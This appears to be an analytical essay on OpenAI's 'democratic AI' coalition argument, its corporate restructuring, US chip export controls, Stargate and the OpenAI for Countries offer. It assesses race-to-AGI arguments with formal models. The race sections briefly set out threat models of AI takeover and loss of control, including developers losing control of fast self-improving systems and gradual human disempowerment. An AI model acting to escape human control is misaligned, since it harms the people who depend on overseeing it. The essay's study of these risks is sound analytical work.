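# OpenAI's democratic AI coalition strategy and OpenAI for Countries

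## Background: OpenAI, its mission and the infrastructure AI needs

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company best known for ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in 2022. Since July 2024 it has argued that the United States and its allies must lead in AI so that a democratic version of the technology prevails over an authoritarian one. To that end, it has signed agreements with military and security agencies. In May 2025 it also launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers foreign governments data centres, localised versions of ChatGPT and training. Much of this work depends on investors' money, electricity, buildings owned by other firms, and chips whose export the US government can block, none of which OpenAI controls.

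*What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (Christopher, June 2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, and that OpenAI has raised more than $185 billion since 2015 but is still far from making a profit. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) puts the company's most recent valuation at $852 billion, after a funding round in March 2026.

### The mission and the company around it

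OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Its mission, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The mission statement does not mention any country or form of government.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled definition. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Christopher uses a stricter definition, a system smarter than humans at all cognitive work.

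OpenAI's research cost too much for it to remain only a nonprofit, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary in which investors could earn at most a hundred times their money. At the end of 2024, the company wrote in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares. It then held talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for nearly a year. On 5 May 2025, the board announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) that the nonprofit would keep control and the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation. Two days later, the company launched OpenAI for Countries.

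OpenAI's restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation can make profits and sell shares like any other company, but must also advance a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI board chair Taylor (2025) valued the Foundation's holding at about $130 billion.

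The Foundation is a minority shareholder whose control comes from special voting rights. It appoints every director of the company and can replace any of them at any time. This may be a weak check on the company, because the two boards have nearly the same members. At the closing, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including Altman, the chief executive, and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee and attends the company's board without a vote. A second director was to move to the same arrangement within a year.

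Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written by critics of the restructuring, says the outcome is contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the first proposal. On its reading of the corporate filings, directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they decide on safety and security, and the Foundation can halt the release of a model. Because that priority covers only safety and security decisions, a decision about which government to supply or where to rent a data centre would presumably fall under the ordinary duty to balance mission and profit, unless the board treated it as a security matter.

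OpenAI is still a private company. It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. In September, Sam Altman postponed the listing, citing AI safety and alignment, according to Revell (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*.

### Training, running and compute

A model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, the system processes an enormous quantity of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Thousands of chips have to work in step, often for months, so developers train models at a few very large sites. Running the trained model to answer users' questions is called inference. A single answer takes little computation, but demand is constant and grows with the number of users. Because each user's question can be processed independently, a developer can run copies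 of the same model in many countries.

A country that wants its citizens' questions processed on its own soil needs chips there to run a model, but those chips alone do not give it the means or know-how to train one. When OpenAI for Countries began, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* that some places might want only an inference model for a specific purpose.

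Both jobs use compute, or processing capacity. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer of GPUs. The industry measures compute in number of chips or, increasingly, in megawatts of electrical power. Chips of different generations differ so much in speed that a count alone is a poor measure of capacity. Owners also replace chips every few years, while the grid connection stays and limits what the site can run. If each chip draws two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, a 100-megawatt site could power about 50,000 chips, and a one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) site about 500,000. Announcements often give the power a site may draw when complete, which can be many times what it draws when it opens.

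In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) acknowledges that some of what OpenAI does may "look weird", including buying huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue and pushing to build data centres around the world. He explains both by a belief in universal prosperity, arguing that making AI cheap for everyone requires a great deal of infrastructure and much lower costs. Axios gave a more commercial explanation when the country programme launched, saying that expansion abroad would help OpenAI's massive investments pay off.

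### Who builds, who owns and who rents

A data centre usually involves several parties. A developer finds the land, obtains the permits and grid connection, and constructs the building. An owner, which may be the developer, an infrastructure fund or a state-backed investor, pays for it and carries the debt. An operator, often a cloud company that rents out computers, such as Microsoft or Oracle, installs the servers and keeps them working. A tenant pays to use the machines. One firm can fill more than one of these roles, and the chips may belong to someone other than the building's owner.

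OpenAI has mostly rented its computing capacity. Christopher mentions the rent it pays to cloud providers and its plans to develop its own chips to control those costs. When it wants capacity that does not yet exist, it can sign an offtake agreement, which commits it to buy capacity from a data centre that someone else builds and owns. The term comes from mining and energy, where a buyer commits to a mine's or a power station's output before construction starts, and the developer uses that commitment to get a bank loan. The buyer need not invest in the building and owns no part of it at the end. If the buyer withdraws, the owner still has the debt and has to find another customer.

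OpenAI's name on a data centre does not show who is paying for it, who will own the site or how firm the commitment is. Many such projects begin with a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intent that is usually not legally binding.

### Why a data centre abroad may need Washington's consent

Export controls are US rules that require a government licence to send certain advanced chips and technology abroad. Their legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. As the Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the act lets the president regulate such exports through the Commerce Department, which keeps a list of controlled items and can require a licence to move them out of the United States, from one foreign country to another, or between parties inside a foreign country. The controls also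 cover many chips made abroad with American technology. A government that wants a large AI data centre will almost certainly want chips of this kind, so it may need US permission to equip one on its own territory.

The US has repeatedly changed which countries need that permission. The current series of controls began in October 2022 with the aim of limiting the computing power available to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of the controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide in tiers and controlled the weights of the most advanced models. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, six days after OpenAI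 for Countries launched, that it would not enforce the rule.

According to a later rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security continued to enforce the chip licence only for countries on certain restricted lists, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever those companies operated. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was on one of the lists until July 2026. The bureau also eased its policy on chip exports to China in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, subject to conditions, for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200.

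A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, and widened the licence requirement for chips. A foreign data centre can now come under that requirement in two main ways.

One is location. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries for which an exporter needs a licence, after the addition of Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to those five are exempt if the exporter reports them and the final recipient or user of the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Who owns and who rents therefore matters legally, since a data centre in Brazil that receives its chips through an American company may avoid a licence requirement that a Brazilian buyer would face.

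An exporter may also need a licence because of a data centre's customers, wherever the data centre is. The rule applies if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or the other embargoed countries, even over the internet. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip speed, summed over one site or several linked ones. If the data centre's operator will not identify its customers, the bureau presumes that the exporter knew. Chips already installed at a foreign site can also require new American authorisation if the use of their capacity changes, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Washington therefore keeps a say over whom the machines may serve, even if another government owns the building and holds all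 the data inside it.

### Stargate and the main dates

OpenAI modelled its foreign projects on a domestic one, the Stargate Project. President Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, with Altman, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle beside him (Nolan, 2025, *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?*). OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting immediately with $100 billion. The $500 billion was a target, as the partners were still finalising definitive agreements. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company from the UAE. SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations, while Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia joined as technology partners.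 The partners promised American jobs and a capability to protect the national security of the United States and its allies. Work began in Texas, where *Introducing OpenAI for Countries* (OpenAI, 2025) names Abilene as the first campus. OpenAI later gave the Stargate name to sites abroad.

The main steps of the strategy, with the US decisions that bear on it, run as follows:

- July 2024: Altman sets out the case for "democratic AI" in the *Washington Post*.
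- 21 January 2025: OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announce Stargate.
- 7 May 2025: OpenAI launches OpenAI for Countries, with a first goal of ten projects.
- 13 May 2025: The US Commerce Department says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 17 May 2025: OpenAI publishes its approach to security in the country programme.
- 22 May 2025: OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate UAE.
- June 2025: The US Defense Department awards OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.
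- 12 September 2025: OpenAI publishes principles for the country programme.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI completes its restructuring.
- 6 February 2026: OpenAI publishes principles for localising ChatGPT.
- 26 April 2026: Altman publishes a new statement of the company's principles.
- 10 July 2026: Washington lets the UAE government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence.
- July 2026: OpenAI issues its National Security Principles, on which security and law-enforcement partners and uses it will support.
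- 19 November 2026: The new US rule on chips and foreign data centres takes effect.

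## The argument that democracies must lead in AI

Altman set out the case for "democratic AI" in an opinion article, "Who will control the future of AI?", which the *Washington Post* published on 25 July 2024. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* and Ma's *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (2024) quote it at length. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

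1. The world has two possible futures. Either the United States and its allies advance a global AI that spreads the technology's benefits and opens access to it, or nations and movements that do not share their values use AI to cement and expand their own power. "There is no third option," Altman wrote.
2. The United States leads now, but authoritarian governments will spend enormous amounts to catch up and overtake it. Altman pointed to China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will rule the world.
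3. Authoritarian governments that took the lead would keep a close hold on AI's scientific, medical and educational benefits. They would also force companies to share user data, and develop new ways of spying on their own citizens and new cyberweapons to use against other countries.
4. Democratic AI is ahead because the American political system has let companies, entrepreneurs and academics research and build.
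5. The nations and technologists who have a lead have a responsibility to choose now.

Conclusion: the United States should lead a global coalition to bring about the democratic future.

Altman asked the coalition for four things. On security, he wanted better cyberdefence to stop hackers stealing model weights and training data. On infrastructure, which he called "destiny", he wanted far more data centres and power plants, and compared them to the early cables that put the United States at the centre of the internet. Under "commercial diplomacy", he wanted clear export controls and investment rules, including rules on which chips, training data and code foreign data centres may hold. As models for global norms, he suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and ICANN, which the US government set up in 1998 to standardise how people navigate the internet.

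Critics noticed how well this argument suited OpenAI. In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that Altman wanted to position AI as a "national champion" deserving subsidy, as every emerging technology sector does. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* found the worry about authoritarian control reasonable but compared the proposals to a wish list for raising the company's profits. The argument may still be sound, but OpenAI's interest in it is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

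The argument also has a gap. Most of its premises are about what would go wrong if authoritarian governments led. Altman describes a future led by the United States as one in which the benefits of AI spread and access to it opens, but the United States could lead without either happening.

### From the op-ed to the White House

On 13 March 2025 Lehane sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) proposed using the op-ed's coalition as the basis for deciding who may buy American chips. It wanted to keep the AI Diffusion Rule's three tiers but put many more countries in the top one.

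- **Tier I** would include American allies and other countries that commit to using AI in ways that promote their citizens' freedoms and that present a relatively low risk of passing chips on. They would face no national cap on compute.
- **Tier II** would include only countries with a history of letting controlled chips or other American technology leak to Tier III. They could still buy, under stricter security, and could earn promotion.
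- **Tier III** would include China, a small group of countries aligned with it and any other country under a US arms embargo. Strict controls on advanced chips would remain for all of them.

Only Tier I has a political test, and a government can pass it by making a commitment. An authoritarian state outside China's circle could qualify by promising to use AI well. Without that promise, the same state would fit none of the three definitions if it had never leaked a chip. OpenAI also described the plan in sales terms. It called the whole world except China and its few allies the "total addressable market", and it described the countries that would prefer "democratic rails" as the part that American companies could serve.

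The submission's main evidence about China was the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had recently released a model called R1. OpenAI judged R1 "at best on par with several US models" but took it as a sign that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, without citing a source for either claim. It also warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate its models or hand over users' data. The risk to data is real for anyone using DeepSeek's own service but much smaller for someone who runs the model on their own machines. A manipulated model could still do harm there.

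OpenAI used the same rivalry to support requests that had little to do with China. It asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, arguing that Chinese firms could escape those rules more easily than American firms. It also asked for the right to train on copyrighted work, and wrote that without it "the race for AI is effectively over". Other companies used the same argument for their own requests. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Meta telling the administration that export controls on open models would take the United States out of the race and let DeepSeek set the world's standard. Nearly every submission that Just Security compared raised concerns about China, and because those concerns can support so many different policies, they give little reason to choose one over another.

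Three months later, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (June 2025) shifted the argument to electricity. The company wrote that China had approved ten nuclear reactors in 2024 and that ten more were "coming online" in 2025. It proposed an American AI Leadership Reserve, modelled on the country's strategic oil stockpile, which would contract for compute years ahead to give investors the confidence to build power plants. It also proposed AI Economic Zones with faster permits, and presented OpenAI for Countries as its answer to governments that wanted AI "on democratic rails". In a further letter to the same White House office in October, OpenAI welcomed the administration's view that the American lead depends on chips, data, talent and energy. China's reactors are evidence that it can power data centres, but not of how it would use them. The June paper also gives, as one reason to build,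 that the world's AI should rest on "American rather than PRC technology", so by this point "democratic" and "American" are nearly interchangeable in OpenAI's argument.

### Four senses of "democratic AI"

OpenAI has used the word "democratic" of AI in at least four senses, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Sense | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A company in a democracy built the system | Where the company is based and which laws bind it |
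| Public input | Ordinary people help to set the system's rules | Who took part, and whether the result bound the company |
| Access | Many people can use the system | Users, prices and availability |
| Restraint | Governments do not use the system to amass control | Contract terms, monitoring and the governments' conduct |

OpenAI sought public input on how AI should behave before it argued that democracies must lead in AI. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in which a broadly representative group of people would deliberate and decide on AI's behavior. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants. The questions included whether an AI system's answers on women's rights should change with the user's country. OpenAI wrote that "no single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions," though it did not intend the results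 to be binding. In a later update, it said that nearly a thousand applicants had competed for the grants and that it would design a process for collecting outside views.

In 2025 OpenAI's formal definitions of democratic AI were mainly about restraint. When it launched the country programme, OpenAI defined democratic AI as AI that protects "long-standing democratic principles", such as users' freedom to direct their AI, a free market, and preventing governments from using AI to amass control. In its March submission, OpenAI also said that governments should not use AI to threaten or coerce other states. This appeared under an epigraph from President Trump's executive order about sustaining "America's global dominance". OpenAI also asked other countries to follow democratic principles "set out by the US government", which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 statement that no single country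 should dictate how AI behaves.

Altman's evidence that democratic AI is ahead is that American companies are ahead. He concludes that if they stay ahead, people everywhere will share the benefits and escape authoritarian control. But a model's country of origin guarantees neither outcome. A government can use a model from San Francisco to monitor dissidents, and a Chinese company can give its model away, as DeepSeek did with R1. OpenAI's own submission calls R1 "freely available". Its release is hard to reconcile with the op-ed's prediction that authoritarian regimes would keep a close hold on AI's benefits. A defender could answer that Beijing tolerates free releases only while they win customers, or that a chatbot is a small part of the benefits Altman had in mind. Both may be true, but they are forecasts about China's conduct that R1's release does not support.

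The technology's origin could still help restrain its use indirectly. An American supplier can write limits on use into a contract and cut off a customer who breaks them, and Washington can attach conditions to a chip licence. OpenAI proposed such conditions for Tier I data centres, including a ban on using them to support human rights violators. This seems to be the best reply on the company's behalf, but it means that citizens' protection depends on the conditions and on the will to enforce them against a paying customer. Both matter most where the customer is not a democracy, as with the United Arab Emirates, the programme's first foreign partner.

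In 2026 the emphasis shifted to access. Altman wrote in April that either a handful of companies could hold power over superintelligence or people could hold it "in a decentralized way", and that OpenAI's goal was therefore to put general AI in as many hands as possible. The Decoder objected that he did not offer competing providers as the alternative, so OpenAI could remain the central supplier while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation. The objection is fair, because even if a billion people have access to one company's model, that company still sets the rules, the price and the terms on which it can withdraw the service.

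### Is there a third option?

The choice Altman presents leaves out at least four outcomes. The United States and China could stay roughly level, with neither able to dominate. They could compete in most things but agree on limits for the most dangerous systems. A few companies could hold more power over AI than any government. Developers could also lose control of what they build, in which case it would matter little which country they worked in.

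OpenAI has taken most of these seriously. In its 2018 Charter, it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it. In his April 2026 principles, Altman names control by a few companies as the danger and does not mention China. He also foresees periods when OpenAI must work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" before it can proceed safely. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) again mentioned neither China nor a race, and suggested that policymakers begin to consider international governance bodies. In September, Altman told the UN Security Council that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models "to impose their worldview on everyone else", as Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports. Even the op-ed's model, the International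 Atomic Energy Agency, includes Russia and China as members.

A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. Most countries cannot train a leading model, so a government that wants one soon may be choosing between an American supplier and a Chinese one. This is a procurement choice, which the government can hedge by buying from both or by running open models on its own machines. Facing that choice does not mean that the whole future of AI divides in two.

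### Does a lead buy time for safety?

The most appealing argument for an American lead is that a developer has time to stop and make its system safe only if it is well ahead of its rivals. How much time the lead gives it depends on how those rivals respond.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a leading developer is 12 months ahead of its rival and needs 6 months of safety work before it can release its next system. It can do the work and still release 6 months ahead. But if the rival sees the leader racing and responds with more money, more engineers or a stolen copy of the model, cutting the lead to 4 months, the leader has to either release with a third of the safety work undone or finish the work and let the rival release first.

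In this example, the lead can shrink by 6 months and still cover the safety work, so whether it is long enough depends on how strongly the rival responds. Neither of OpenAI's 2025 papers estimates the strength of that response. The leader must also be willing to use its lead for safety. A government or company that treats every lost month as a gain for China will find it hard to use six months for safety work.

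Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the best-known formal model of the problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

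Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and a leader 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. If the leader took more precautions, the second team would gain by cutting its own and overtaking the leader.

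When none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), again capped at 1. For two teams with μ = 1 and full enmity, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if the teams know nothing and 67% if they have complete information. With complete information, adding a third team raises the chance to 75%, while keeping two teams but halving their enmity lowers it to 42%. A higher μ also reduces the danger, because skill then matters more relative to skimping on precautions.

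The model gives some support to both sides. A wide lead makes the leader safer, as advocates of American leadership believe, but a thin lead helps very little, and OpenAI described the American lead as thin in March 2025. Enmity increases the danger, and arguing that the other side's victory would end freedom pushes *e* towards 1. But the model cannot show whether a country should try to widen its lead, because chance determines each team's capabilities. Teams cannot invest to get further ahead or respond to a rival who does. They also cannot negotiate, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest trust-building, joint projects and agreements as ways out of the equilibrium.

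Their finding that information is dangerous also depends on that restriction. A later paper on AI races, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), reports that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The two results are compatible. A team that can only compete may behave better if it does not know how close its rival is, but two teams that have agreed to slow down each need to know whether the other is keeping the agreement.

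The follower's behaviour matters as well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development during a race, and compared the effects of the level of risk, their own taste for risk and their position. Falling behind led people to choose unsafe development more often. If governments behave similarly, a large American lead might let American developers slow down but push Chinese developers to take more chances, and a disaster in China would also affect other countries. The experiment was a stylised game, so it is weak evidence about states, but it points to a risk that calculations about the leader's safety leave out.

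### The case for racing and the case against

Leopold Aschenbrenner made one of the most forceful cases for racing in his 2024 forecast of the coming decade in AI, which reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington. He wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes him and reconstructs the reasoning before arguing against it. The reasoning is that AGI is feasible soon, and that whoever controls it alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. On this view, a country's security therefore depends on who gets there first, and some rival is already racing or soon will be.

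Those who hold this view respond to safety concerns by arguing that slowing AI down would also slow safety work. Researchers may need highly capable systems to learn how to control them, and may even use AI to do the research. Supporters also argue that faster progress would bring cures and economic growth sooner.

On these assumptions, the two powers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would do better if neither raced than if both did, but whatever the other does, each does better by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign the outcomes illustrative values, of which only the order matters, and then revise them.

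| One state's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

They lower the value of a mutual race because solving the technical control problem would remove only one of several dangers. Someone could still use an obedient AGI to seize power, a frightened rival could start a preventive war, and people could gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control even if no machine rebels. Laws and treaties against these dangers take time, and a race leaves less of it. A race also weakens technical safety work. Testing a model for dangerous abilities has little point if nobody will stop when the model fails, and if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems.

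Racing alone is less valuable because a small lead may not bring dominance. A country might dominate its rivals with systems fifteen generations ahead of theirs, but not with systems one generation ahead. Leads are also hard to keep. The paper puts AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only the top level can stop a well-resourced state, so a rival could steal the model and erase the lead. Altman's call for better security therefore seems stronger than his call for speed.

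A defender of racing can fairly reply that, even with the revised numbers in the same table, a state does better by racing if its rival races, scoring 1 rather than 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, arguing that no state is ever in that position. Holding back makes a rival less likely to race, while racing gives it a reason to join in, so expecting a race can help cause one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make joint safety research much harder and could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seemed worse.

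Defenders can also say that AI systems may soon improve themselves so quickly that a small lead becomes a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the possibility but reply that developers are most likely to lose control of AI when it is progressing that fast, and that losing control would leave no country with the advantage.

Their alternatives are less developed than their criticisms. They want cooperation based on agreed safety rules, inspections and penalties for cheating, but they admit that few people have made concrete proposals for enforcement beyond economic sanctions. They also consider a scheme by Hendrycks and colleagues in which states would deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any such project. They think this might buy time but could escalate into war, and that it would probably not last because better algorithms will eventually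 make large, easily targeted data centres unnecessary.

The case against racing seems stronger overall, provided that the rival's behaviour really does depend on one's own. OpenAI also has more to prove than a government, which can justify racing by its own country's security. Because OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, it has to show that an American victory would be much better for the world, which requires evidence about how the United States and its partners would use their power.

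### China's aims and the size of the lead

In mid-2025 there was little public evidence that China was racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support for that idea in China's public rhetoric, investment or concentration of resources. They add that governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers were publishing their models' weights, all of which would be surprising in a real race. This evidence is now more than a year old and would not reveal secret programmes.

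China's 2030 goal shows ambition, but a country can want the world's leading AI industry without trying to build AGI before anyone else. OpenAI's other evidence doesn't show that China is racing to AGI either. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI warned that China would spread DeepSeek's models through the Belt and Road, its foreign infrastructure programme, as it had spread Huawei's equipment. That describes a contest for customers. Giving models away makes sense in such a contest, but it would be a strange way to seek a decisive advantage. Losing customers to China would not be the kind of irreversible defeat that could justify taking large risks with safety.

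More recent Chinese statements point towards cooperation. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation at the Security Council in September 2026, and Xi Jinping said in Washington a day later that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Governments often make such statements and then act differently, but at that Security Council session the United States opposed a global regulator.

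Claims about the size of the lead vary with the speaker's purpose. OpenAI called it narrow and shrinking in March 2025, when it wanted federal help. While rejecting international control in September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" (The Korea Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Neither gave the lead in months, which one would need to judge how much safety work it allows. If the lead is large, the United States has room to slow down, but if it is thin, racing to protect it leaves little time for safety, which strengthens the case for an agreement.

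By then Altman was no longer arguing for speed. On 14 September 2026 he wrote that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and that American competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. In *Sam Altman urges caution on AI*, Raj (2026) set Altman's remarks beside Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". Nine days later, at the Security Council, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told governments not to accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, which he said "is not a law of nature" but a product of the companies' own choices.

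## What OpenAI for Countries offers and what it asks in return

On 7 May 2025, OpenAI turned its case for a democratic coalition into an offer to governments. It promised to help a partner country build data centres and set up a national start-up fund, to give the country's citizens a customised ChatGPT, and to keep improving the security and safety of its own models. In return, the partner would invest in expanding Stargate. Lehane told Axios that the deals would not follow one template, and OpenAI left the price, ownership and legal form of each part open. The table combines the launch terms with details from later documents and deals.

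| Part of the offer | Who pays | Who owns and operates | Who decides | What OpenAI gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre in the country | The partner helps; outside investors may join | Varies; other companies often build the site | The parties to the deal, with Washington controlling the chips | Capacity it can rent instead of build |
| Customised ChatGPT | Unstated at launch | OpenAI | The partner describes its needs; OpenAI sets the limits | Users and public-sector customers |
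| Security and safety controls | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Protection for its models |
| Start-up fund | Local investors and OpenAI | Unstated | Unstated | Companies that build on its models |
| Investment in Stargate | The partner | Unstated | Unstated | Capital for more computing power |

### The five parts of the offer

The data centre is probably the most expensive part of the offer, and OpenAI has often been a customer. In Norway and the United Arab Emirates, it is working with other companies to build data centres and become the centres' first customer, according to Business Standard's *With 'OpenAI for Countries', ChatGPT maker seeks to increase global AI use* (2026).

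OpenAI has committed to less in Argentina, where it signed a letter of intent with Sur Energy to explore a large data centre, according to OpenAI's *Argentina’s AI opportunity*. Sur Energy would develop the site and its energy supply, assemble a consortium and bring in a cloud infrastructure developer. OpenAI "welcomes the potential opportunity to become an offtaker", meaning it might later agree to buy capacity.

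OpenAI presents local data centres partly as a way to support data sovereignty, a state's legal and practical control over data about its people and institutions. Storing records in the country can help, because its courts and regulators can reach them more easily. But this does not necessarily give the state control over the model that processes the records.

OpenAI promised to adapt ChatGPT to each country's language and culture, and expected this to improve healthcare, education and public services. It did not say at launch who would pay for the customised service. Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free ChatGPT Plus (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). Plus normally costs about $20 a month, so the state, OpenAI or both must cover the cost. Axios described how much customisation OpenAI would allow as a major open question for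 governments choosing between American and Chinese systems.

Better security is an odd benefit for OpenAI to promise, because the company would have to do much of this work anyway to protect its own models. Partners do benefit if the work keeps criminals out of a system that handles their citizens' data. OpenAI also expressed interest in this part of the announcement in new ways for the public to shape AI around the world, but it did not commit to any.

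OpenAI promised to invest its own capital alongside local money in the start-up fund, but did not say how large the fund would be, how much each side would contribute or who would manage it. Its later start-up schemes rely heavily on non-cash support. In Greece, according to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), founders receive OpenAI technology and credits, mentoring, workshops and international exposure. In Italy, OpenAI works with an existing investment fund to give start-ups similar technology, credits and mentoring. Credits are prepaid use of OpenAI's models. They probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, and a start-up that builds its product with them may become a paying customer when they run out.

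OpenAI described the partner's investment in two ways. On 7 May, it wrote that partners would invest in "the global Stargate Project", which a government could read as including its own site. Ten days later, in a paper on the programme's security, OpenAI referred to partner nations' commitments to expand Stargate "here in the U.S." Under the second description, a foreign government would help pay for American infrastructure. Neither document gives an amount or specifies whether the partner would receive shares, computing capacity or anything else in return.

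### Who controls the models

In the security paper, OpenAI set out three principles for the country programme. It would extend and maintain "our technology leadership", build a broad international coalition to promote democratic AI built in the United States, and keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. OpenAI acknowledged that its mission is global but argued that working closely with the US government was the best way to advance democratic AI.

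If the most advanced infrastructure stays in America, as the last principle requires, a data centre in Norway or South Korea will always be behind the best American one. A government may still find the offer worthwhile, since it can run a useful public service without the world's best data centre. But the programme's stated purpose is to prevent partners from catching up with the United States, so it is a poor fit for a government that hopes to do so.

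The coalition also makes the technology lead harder to protect. Each foreign site that runs a model needs a copy of its weights, which gives thieves another place to try. OpenAI proposed three safeguards:

- **Model security.** OpenAI uses protections built into hardware, encryption and a "zero-trust" design, in which the system checks every request for access, including those from inside the network. It also promised to invest in defences against physical break-ins, disloyal insiders, tampering in the supply chain and advanced hacking.
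- **Personnel oversight.** Nobody may have access to OpenAI's information systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval. OpenAI monitors and audits the people who do have access.
- **Pre-deployment reviews.** OpenAI assesses the risk of each new model before deploying it. Some advanced models may pose risks that make them unsuitable for certain sites under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

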